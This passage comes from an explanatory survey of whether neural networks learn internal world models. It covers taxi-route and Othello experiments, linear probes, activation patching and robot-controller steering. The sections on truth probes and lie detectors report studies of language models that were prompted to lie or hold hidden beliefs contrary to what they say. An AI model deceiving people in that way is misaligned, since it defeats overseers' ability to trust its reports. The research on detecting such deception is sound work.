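For the coasting camera, the equivalent control is to hold the cart still for a second and then release it. If the cart still catches up with the ball, something other than the cart's motion must have preserved information about the ball's speed. Once all these other explanations are ruled out, success is good evidence that the controller stores information about the hidden target, although tracking one moving ball requires very little information.

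### The taxi map

A network that gives directions in a city seems to need much more than this. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, took the start and end points of real New York taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "southwest". They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move. Some learned from shortest paths, some from shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from random walks.

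The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Their top choice of next move was legal almost 100% of the time, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places.

A system can make legal moves without any information about the current position. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two positions may also allow the same short sequences of moves and differ only in which longer sequences are legal. Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole sequences, counting a move as accepted if the network gives it a probability above 1%.

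Their **compression** test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after different histories that lead to the same state. For example, a taxi that goes east and then north may reach the same corner as one that goes north and then east. If both taxis also have the same destination, the network should accept the same moves for each from that corner.

The **distinction** test checks whether the network tells different states apart. It looks for the shortest sequences that are legal from one state but not from another. Recall is the share of these sequences that the network accepts from the first state but not the second. Precision is the share of sequences accepted by the network from only one state that are in fact legal from only that state.

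Vafa and colleagues also forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their moves with random legal ones. A route to the destination always remained. In the table, 1 is a perfect score, and the last three columns show the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
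| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The networks trained on shortest paths were good at finding them but almost always failed after a few wrong turns. The network trained on random walks handled wrong turns much better, though it still failed half of the compression test. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by its routes, and found streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the rate the network made them, the map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's mistakes weren't just occasional slips.

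### A good map and a lost driver

That conclusion now looks too strong for the random-walk network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its activations and found an accurate map of intersections and streets, which the network uses to choose moves. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. The problem was that the network sometimes lost track of its position on the map, especially on long routes. Half the routes used to draw the street map joined places at least 32 moves apart, whereas training routes typically started about 9 moves from their destination.

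A driver with a perfect map who thinks he is one street west of his actual position will make turns that seem to come from a bad map. His errors are systematic, so comparing them with random errors at the same rate can't rule out the possibility that his map is right and he is only mistaken about where he is.

The compression test had a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place. The network had the right location for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The score therefore depended heavily on how difficult the rest of the journey was. Strengthening the network's signal for its true position raised the score from 0.52 to 0.69 and improved the network's performance on detours.

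Under Vafa and colleagues' definition, which considers only output, a network has recovered a map if it accepts all legal sequences and no others. The random-walk network fails this test, which matters to anyone relying on its directions. But the failure doesn't show that the network lacks a coherent internal map.

By contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections when they applied the same method to the network trained on exact shortest paths. This internal evidence is consistent with that network's poor behavioural scores.

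Later work has changed the training and the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 for a network that also learned to predict its own next internal state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that networks trained to predict several moves at once treated routes to the same state more alike but told different states apart slightly less precisely. The 1% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) offers a test based on adversarial sequences that doesn't need a threshold.

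### Planets and new tasks

A network might also model its training task well in a way that doesn't help with related tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this by training a network a little further on a small new dataset and checking what it predicts for inputs the dataset doesn't cover. They call this an inductive bias probe, although it uses only the network's outputs.

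Their simplest example is an agent on a line of five positions that can move left, move right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right" both take it from position 1 to position 2. The experimenters randomly label each position 0 or 1 and train the network on a few labelled sequences. A network that extrapolates from positions should give these two sequences the same label, whatever the random labels are, and should often give different labels to sequences that end in different positions. A transformer scored 0.48 out of 1 for treating sequences that end in the same position alike, and 0.68 for distinguishing those that end in different positions. Its top prediction for the next move had always been legal, but a program that always answered "stay" would achieve that too.

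Vafa and colleagues then trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. After further training on examples of this force, the transformer predicted it poorly. The researchers searched for formulas that fitted these force predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

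This shows that the transformer didn't apply Newton's law to the new task, but it may still have had another model of the orbits. Kepler predicted planetary positions from ellipses without knowing about gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer's original design made it hard to learn either Kepler's approach or Newton's. The design divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated code, so the transformer had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate the force.

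Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. In a network given 100 past positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). In a network given only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The first network, which used ellipses, predicted orbits better. These were simplified simulations, and readable activations don't show that either network would apply what it had learned to a new task. Still, the results are a good reason not to conclude that a network has no model just because it hasn't learned Newton's law.

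### When partial rules are enough

Partial rules can work very well when a task stays close to familiar situations and many states call for the same action. The shortest-path taxi network couldn't have memorized every case, because there are about 21 million pairs of current intersection and destination and it saw only 2.9 million routes. Beckmann and colleagues found that it tracks the direction of the destination. In a city laid out mostly as a grid, heading that way and following common patterns of turns will usually work. A detour takes the taxi to places where those patterns no longer apply.

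Vafa and colleagues' 2025 experiments also included networks trained on Othello, a board game in which players place and flip disks. They trained these networks further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They suggest that the networks recover "enough of" the board to find legal moves. Such a partial board is enough to continue a game, but not always to determine which player has more disks.

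Coherence matters when a system has to reach the same conclusion from different histories, recover from unusual events or answer new questions about the same situation. Vafa and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle with a complete set of clues, but scored only 0.21 on compression, a test of whether it recognized when different incomplete sets of clues left the same arrangements possible.

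Training on unusual positions can push a network to learn more than partial rules. In the same study, an Othello network trained on championship games failed as soon as the experimenters forced unusual moves, while one trained on artificially generated games played almost perfectly. Championship players rarely reach strange positions, so a network trained only on their games is rarely penalised for handling those positions badly.

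## Measuring and altering activity inside learned networks

Behavioural tests did not settle whether an Othello network tracks the whole board or only enough of it to find legal moves. Researchers can use a probe to check whether the board can be decoded from the network's activations, then alter those activations to test whether the network uses that information.

### Linear probes and control tasks

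The simplest decoder is a linear probe. Suppose a language model has processed a sentence, and *h* is the list of numbers it computed for one word. To predict the word's part of speech, the probe calculates

*p* = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

Here *A* is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer. Each row gives a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, and *b* adds a constant to each sum. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If "noun" scores 2 and "verb" scores −1, the probe gives "noun" a probability of *e*²/(*e*² + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.95. Training adjusts *A* and *b* on words that people have labelled, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

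A probe can be accurate for two very different reasons. The activations may encode parts of speech, or they may only show which word it is, with the probe memorizing that "table" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 parts of speech, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. Knowledge of grammar is useless for this control task. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

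selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

The table shows their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018, in percentages and percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

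The probes are equally good at the real task, but the network with 1,000 hidden units learned meaningless tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer, which makes it easier to memorize their tags.

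This explanation also points to a weakness in the method. If the activations identify the word, they also carry information about its random tag, so success in predicting the tag isn't due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the property is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, interprets low selectivity in much the same way.

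Researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when copied into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. The score was the chance of ranking a working state above a failing one, and the real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. The evidence is much clearer for some properties. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes for whether a count was odd or even stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

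Another advantage of linear probes is that if one can extract some information, the network's later layers, which are far more capable, can probably extract it too. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt in which an adult can surely follow any clues that a child can. But the later layers may also extract information that a linear probe can't, so a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent.

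### Probes for truth

Several groups have trained probes to tell whether a sentence is true, partly in the hope of detecting lies by language models. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two of these methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. One, by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, learns from sentences labelled true or false. Yetman reports that the probes were between 72.2% and 97.3% accurate across six sets of such sentences. On negated versions of the same sentences, their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. Adding other negated sentences to the training data didn't solve the problem.

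A probe can do worse than chance if it has learned something that usually accompanies truth. Suppose an internal state registers only whether the names in a sentence belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do. In plain sentences about capitals, the names belong together exactly when the sentence is true, so the state carries a full bit of information about truth. Negation reverses this relationship. "Paris is not the capital of France" has matching names but is false, and a probe trained on plain sentences will get every negated sentence wrong. In an equal mixture of plain and negated sentences, the state carries no information about truth.

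Yetman replies that if a probe succeeds on the original sentences, the activations still carry information about truth in those sentences, even if through another feature. Similarly, cells in the primary visual cortex respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, and the brain uses their signals as information about objects. This is a fair point about information, but it doesn't identify the other feature. The comparison also depends on the brain's use of the signals, and a probe can't show that a language model uses the feature to judge truth.

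The other method, by Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It looks for a pattern in the activations that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities adding up to one, as their probabilities of being true should. But many properties other than truth also meet this condition. For example, someone who believes in astrology also accepts either a sentence or its negation, and rarely both. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes a proof that for every probe of this kind there is an arbitrary one that satisfies the training condition equally well. It adds that such a probe may find what is true from someone else's point of view. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* therefore treats this kind of coherence as one requirement for a belief, alongside accuracy and use.

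*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that the result on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. It trained probes on plain sentences and tested them on negated ones, in models from Llama 2 with 7 billion weights to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. It counted any score better than chance as a success, which is a low bar. According to the review of earlier work in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth probes have since generalized well across simple logical changes to a sentence, but less well to difficult quiz questions. Training on more than 40 varied datasets helps. Truth probes don't always fail on negation, but they aren't general truth detectors. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes with only two possible answers often confidently classified statements as true or false when the statements were neither.

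### Copying activations between runs

Even a perfectly accurate probe wouldn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine an Othello network whose activations preserve only the list of moves. A probe that had learned the rules during its own training could compute the board from that list, even though the network never did.

Activation patching tests for use by copying activations from one run into another. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a language model that should continue "I ate these" with "apples" rather than "apple". To find where the model stores whether the word is plural, a researcher could do the following:

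1. Run the model on "I ate these" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "I ate this" and record how strongly it prefers "apple".
3. Run it on "I ate this" again, but at one layer replace the activations for "this" with the saved ones for "these", and let the rest of the computation continue.

Let *m* be the model's score for "apples" minus its score for "apple". The effect of the patch is

*E* = (*m*<sub>patched</sub> − *m*<sub>this</sub>) / (*m*<sub>these</sub> − *m*<sub>this</sub>)

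If *m* is 3 for "these", −2 for "this" and 2 after the patch, the effect is (2 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. The effect is 0 if the patch made no difference and 1 if it changed the preference completely.

A network may use certain activations even if altering them has little effect. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. Both were burning the house, but preventing only one would not have saved it. Networks often hold the same information in several places, so researchers may have to alter the likely places one at a time and then together. This duplication also complicates a common test, in which researchers use a probe to find a direction in the activations, delete that direction and check whether performance drops. *Refit the Probe* argues that deleting a single direction doesn't test whether the network needs the information.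 Researchers could train a new probe after the deletion to check whether the information is still there.

A large effect can also be misleading, because the copied activations may carry information about several properties. Harding proposed checking for this by altering the information about one property, then running probes for others. If those probes' predictions haven't changed, the intervention was reasonably specific.

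### A board learned from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), the best-known study of how a network represents a world internally, used both methods. It studied the game of Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so you can't read who owns a square directly from a list of moves.

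Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 labels, one for each square where a player can move. The researchers didn't give it the rules or any information about the board, such as which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorized games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. On ordinary games, including those with the missing opening, that network's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

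They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong on 47% of squares. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer did far better on the trained network, with errors as low as 1.7%, but were wrong on at least 25.4% of squares on an untrained one. This comparison helps answer Goldstein and Levinstein's worry that a probe could work out the board itself from a record of moves. Such a probe should also have done well on the untrained network, as long as that network preserved the moves in an equally readable form.

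To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a square, decided what its new state should be, and repeatedly adjusted the activations *x* until the probe read the altered board *B′*:

*x′* = *x* − *α* ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B′*)/∂*x*

Here *L* measures how far the probe's reading *p*(*x*) is from *B′*, and *α* sets the size of each adjustment. The weights of the network and the probe stay fixed. Editing one layer isn't enough, because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the real board. In one example, a disc the researchers had flipped at one layer flipped back at the next. They got the best results by repeating the edit over five layers.

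If an altered board has eight legal moves, the network's eight likeliest predictions should be exactly those moves. Li and colleagues counted the illegal moves these predictions included and the legal ones they left out. Across 1,000 boards that could arise in a real game, the network averaged 0.12 errors per board after editing, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means the edited network predicted about one illegal move for every 17 boards. With the number of errors as *m* in the patching formula and zero errors as the target, the effect is 0.96.

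Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game could reach, and the average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are especially informative because the network couldn't have stored the right moves for boards that could not have appeared in its training games. It could still find those moves if it combined the states of individual squares according to something like the rules.

Li and colleagues also flipped squares one at a time to see which ones affected a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In a network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. This makes sense because expert players consider much more of the board than they need to check whether a move is legal.

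### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly, since linear probes couldn't decode it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes worked on the same network when trained to identify whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its color. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75%.

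A little algebra explains the difference. Let *r* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

*c* = *r* × *t*

Even if a network represented both *r* and *t* in the simplest possible way, a linear probe couldn't read the colour from them, because no weighted sum of two numbers gives their product in all four cases. A probe with a hidden layer can read the colour.

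The new probes also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction for "mine" on that square to the activations at every layer. The average error after such edits was 0.10, about the same as with the earlier method, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. They also found parts of the network that attend only to one player's moves, and activations that record which discs the latest move flips. Both findings are consistent with a network that tracks "mine" and "yours".

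Nanda and colleagues caution against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. The legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, although black and white seem the obvious way to describe the board. They also imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron representing the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this a nonlinear code, even though the neuron directly represents the quantity Newton's law uses.

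Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the probing to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board without labels with up to 99% accuracy, and say the models learned very similar features of it. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one network's design.

The evidence that Othello networks represent the board internally is therefore strong, but the evidence that they have a full world model is somewhat weaker. The network computes how each move it receives changes the board, which is an important part of predicting the consequences of actions. But decoding or editing its representation of the current board does not show that it computes the board that would result from a move that has not been made.

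### Interventions that mislead

An intervention can produce the right output without acting on the state the network normally uses. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching can activate pathways that are idle in ordinary runs. For example, a network might receive a signal *s*, either 1 for "left" or −1 for "right", compute three internal numbers (*a* = *s*, *b* = 0 and *c* = *s*), and output 2*b* + *c*. The output formula doesn't include *a*, and *b* is always 0 in ordinary runs, so only *c* affects the output.

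Suppose a researcher patches a "left" run only along the direction in which *a* and *b* increase together, giving *a* + *b* the value it has in a "right" run. Because *a* + *b* is 1 in a "left" run and −1 in a "right" run, the patch subtracts 1 from both *a* and *b*.

| Run | *a* | *b* | *c* | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Left, after the patch | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

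The output changes from "left" to "right", an effect of exactly 1, even though the network never uses *a* + *b*. A probe would also find that *a* + *b* predicts the signal perfectly. The patch used the information in *a*, which has no effect on the output, to change *b*, which is normally inactive but can affect the output. Patching *a* or *b* alone would have no effect, and patching *c* alone would have the full effect. Another warning sign is that *b* is never −1 in an ordinary run.

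The Othello edits could have the same flaw, since they too put the network into unusual states, but this seems unlikely. Nanda and colleagues took their directions from probes trained only to read the board, so they weren't searching for whatever changed the output most. An idle pathway would also have to exist for many squares and produce the right combinations of moves even on impossible boards.

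Claims that a network carries out a particular algorithm are also hard to test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a good explanation of a network has to match its activations at each step, not just its final output. Checking this requires a mapping between the activations and the algorithm's variables. Denis Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that if researchers may use any mapping, they can match almost any network to any algorithm.

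Suppose a network takes two digits and outputs whether they add up to 10 or more, using only a table of 100 cells. Each pair of digits switches on its own cell, which stores a fixed answer. A researcher who believes the network adds the digits could label each cell with a sum, such as "sum 11" for 3 and 8 or "sum 5" for 2 and 3. To test the effect of changing the sum from 11 to 5, the researcher switches off the first cell and switches on the second. The answer changes from yes to no, as the theory predicts. Every other test of this kind will also succeed, although the network never adds anything, since the researcher did the addition when labelling the cells. Someone else could label the same cells to support a different algorithm, such as subtracting the first digit from 10 and comparing the result with the second.

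This revives Haselager and colleagues' complaint that someone free to choose a mapping can find representations nearly anywhere. Intervention answers the complaint only if researchers restrict the mapping. They can require it to work on cases they didn't use to construct it. A mapping fitted to 80 cells of the table of digits would fail this test, because it would have no labels for the other 20. They can also require the mapping to be simple, so that it can't carry out the algorithm itself. Nanda and colleagues met both requirements by using the same few directions for each square in every game and testing the probes on new games.

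But requiring a simple probe assumes that networks store information in a simple form. Using only linear probes, Li and colleagues would have missed the board altogether, and the simple code was found only because someone thought to look for "mine" and "yours". A network might use a code that has no simple description in any terms people would think to try.

### When the internal state is wrong

An internal representation must also be capable of error. After experimenters edit the Othello network's internal board, it disagrees with the moves the network has received, and the network's predictions follow the edited board even when this makes them illegal on the real one. Errors that arose in ordinary runs, without an edit, would be more convincing if the decoded state were wrong and the network made exactly the mistakes one would expect from that state.

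Nanda and colleagues' probes became less accurate at reading the board towards the end of an Othello game, but the network went on finding legal moves. From about move 30, it often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, even when the researchers looked only for the squares that made each move legal. Few squares are empty late in the game and most of them are legal moves, so the network may be using a shortcut. It still uses the board as well, because edits to its representation of the board late in the game reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112.

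If a probe reads one disc wrongly in such a position, the network may represent the board incorrectly, it may never have finished computing the board, or the probe may have misread the network's activity. Researchers could separate these possibilities by collecting ordinary positions where the decoded board and the real board allow different moves, and checking which board the network's predictions fit. The network trained on random games makes too few mistakes for this test. The one trained on championship games would be better, since its top prediction is illegal 5.17% of the time.

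Beckmann and colleagues' taxi network is a better example of natural error. It sometimes lost track of its position on an accurate map, and it handled detours better when the researchers strengthened its signal for the true position.

Errors are harder to establish in language models because the probes are less reliable. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examined models that had acquired false facts from instructions or further training. Truth probes tended to classify these facts as true on multiple-choice questions, as expected if the models represented them as true. This tendency was weaker on chat transcripts. There, the probes also tended to classify the false facts as true in the original model, which had not acquired them, so the probes may work less well on chats.

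Lies are a further test, because a lying model should represent one thing and say another. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four lie detectors, two of them probes. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion weights, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had led the models to lie. Cooney also tested 13 models with hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. On these, both probes did much worse, as did a detector based on the probabilities the models gave to words. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Researchers can check an Othello probe by replaying the moves on a real board, but they have no comparable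 way to check what a language model believes.

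## Evidence from inside trained robot controllers

Researchers can check what they decode from a robot controller more easily than what a language model believes, because a simulator records the exact position of every object. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are language models trained further to move a robot, so probes and interventions work on them too. These methods can help show whether what the model learned from language still matters when it only controls a robot arm, and whether it predicts the effects of its movements.

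### From images and words to movements

*Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) describes the parts of OpenVLA, a widely studied open model. Two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, turn the camera image into lists of numbers, and a small network called a projector converts these into the format a language model uses for words. The language model processes the image and the instruction together as one sequence. OpenVLA receives only the current image, so if a mug disappears behind a box, the controller keeps no record of it.

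To make the model output movements instead of words, engineers reassign some of its rarely used tokens (words or pieces of words) as codes for movements. They then train it on demonstrations to output only those codes.

π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 use a separate network, the action expert, which produces several movements at once. It learns by flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated movement *x*₁ with random noise *x*₀,

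*x*<sub>*t*</sub> = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t x*₁

and the expert learns to predict the difference *x*₁ − *x*₀ from the mixture, the image and the instruction. If the noise is −1 and the right movement is 3, for example, the halfway mixture is 1 and the expert should answer 4. To control the robot, the expert starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until it arrives at a movement. In π0.5 the expert shares its layers with the vision-language model and can read that model's activations throughout. In GR00T N1.7 it reads them only at alternate layers, and takes in the instruction only at every fourth layer.

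### A loop through the world

A robot's movements change the next images from its camera. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which activations determine a movement, the movement changes the physical scene, and the scene determines the next activations. The Othello experiments had no such loop, because the researchers chose the list of moves and the network's predictions did not change the board.

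The control loop makes probes harder to interpret. Suppose a probe predicts from a network's activations that a mug will be 5 cm higher in half a second. The network may have predicted the effect of lifting the mug, or its activations may contain only the command to lift, and the probe may have learned that mugs go up after that command.

Interventions are also harder to interpret. If an edit slows the arm down, the camera soon records different images, so later activations change because of those images as well as the edit. Researchers can avoid this by using recorded images and comparing only the next predicted movements, but then they don't learn whether the robot would have corrected itself. In the experiments in *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 planned 16 movements at a time but carried out only eight before planning again from new images, which gave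 it a chance to correct itself after 0.4 seconds.

### Neurons for "slow"

The first attempt to steer a large robot controller through its internal concepts was Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They studied OpenVLA and π0-FAST, an earlier relative of π0.5 that also outputs movement codes. Both contain feed-forward layers, in which each neuron *i* adds a fixed list of numbers *w*<sub>*i*</sub> to the network's activations, multiplied by how active the neuron is:

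FFN(*x*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) *w*<sub>*i*</sub>

The model calculates its token probabilities from its final activations. Each *w*<sub>*i*</sub> has the same format as those activations, so researchers can apply the same calculation to *w*<sub>*i*</sub> alone and see which tokens get the highest probabilities. For one neuron in the fifteenth of the robot model's 18 layers, these tokens included "tough", "strength" and "toughness". For one in the last layer, they included Spanish first names.

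Häon and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer and looked for a pattern shared by at least four of a neuron's top 30 tokens. They found such patterns about as often in the robot model as in the vision-language model it came from. They estimated that robot training had repurposed fewer than 25% of the feed-forward neurons to predict actions. Movement codes appeared among the top tokens in every layer but were most common in the last.

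This is good evidence that the network keeps content from its language training, although it never outputs a word. But some of that content, such as Spanish first names, is presumably of little use to a robot controller. The content could be left over and have no effect, because training doesn't select against weights that don't hurt performance.

Häon and colleagues tested whether any of this content affects movement. They picked small groups of neurons by the words they were most strongly associated with, and held their activity at a fixed value whatever the input. They tried this with OpenVLA on ten long simulated tasks. Activating "fast" neurons moved the robot's hand 27.73% further on average than activating "slow" ones, and 148.54% further in the most extreme setting. These figures compare the two interventions, so they don't show how much either one changed the robot's normal movement.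 Activating "up" neurons from the first half of the network had almost no effect, with an average displacement of 0.007 compared with 0.086 for those from the second half.

They then trained π0-FAST to control a real UR5 arm in two tasks, putting a toy penguin in a basket and putting a toy seal on a plate. The demonstrations varied in height or speed, but the instructions contained no mention of this. Activating six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths over ten attempts, and activating six "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. Adding words such as "slow safe" to the instruction had less effect, and activating six random neurons made little difference.

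There are reasons for caution about these results. Altering the "high" and "fast" neurons changed behaviour little, perhaps, as Häon and colleagues suggest, because the arm's normal movements already counted as high and fast. The speed test also measured only planned speed. The researchers calculated what each altered network would do but always executed the unaltered network's choice, which kept the camera images the same for every comparison. In the height test, the arm did carry out the altered movements.

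The "slow" group was also mixed. Three of its six neurons mainly favoured forms of "safe", and another had four movement codes among its top ten tokens. That neuron could have slowed the arm by favouring those codes directly, without involving the meaning of "slow".

Holding neurons at a fixed value shows how they can affect a movement. By Harding's criteria, their activity represents slowness only if, in ordinary runs, it also carries information about speed and the controller uses that information. The weak effect of the written words suggests that the instruction may not activate these neurons much in normal operation.

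### Following the instruction or the scene

A controller that has learned to tidy one kitchen may do well without using its instructions, because the scene shows which task to do. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested how much the instruction affects π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten simulated tasks, kept the images the same, and changed the instruction in five ways.

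| Change | Example | Effect on the planned movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym | "mug" becomes "cup" | Small |
| More general term | "mug" becomes "drinking vessel" | Small |
| Object not in the scene | "mug" becomes "trombone" | Small |
| Opposite direction | "left plate" becomes "right plate" | Large, especially in early layers |
| No instruction | (empty) | Large |

To locate these effects, they patched activations from the original instruction into the action expert one layer at a time and measured how each patch changed the expert's error relative to the demonstrated movement. In GR00T N1.7, language mattered mostly in the early layers, in a repeating pattern that roughly matches where the expert reads from the vision-language model. In π0.5, the effects appeared in the first layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12.

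Patching every layer is slow, so for most of the study Wulff and Cangelosi estimated the effects from gradients, which show how the error would respond to a very small change. They then patched some layers to check the estimates. The estimates correlated with the real effects at 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. At several layers of π0.5, the estimated effect of reversing a direction was close to zero, but the real effect was far larger and had the opposite sign. The layer-by-layer results for π0.5 are therefore reliable only at the layers the researchers patched.

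The size of a change in the activations also poorly predicted how much it affected the movement. In GR00T N1.7, swapping "left" and "right" barely altered the overall pattern of activations but had some of the largest effects on the movement.

Both controllers clearly respond to language, but this experiment can't show that they understand it, because Wulff and Cangelosi always compared the result with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one, a controller will move away from the demonstration whether it correctly heads right or the change just disrupts its behavior. The small effect of "trombone" is more informative. A controller that depended on the noun to find its target should have been disrupted, so these controllers probably relied on the scene to decide what to pick up.

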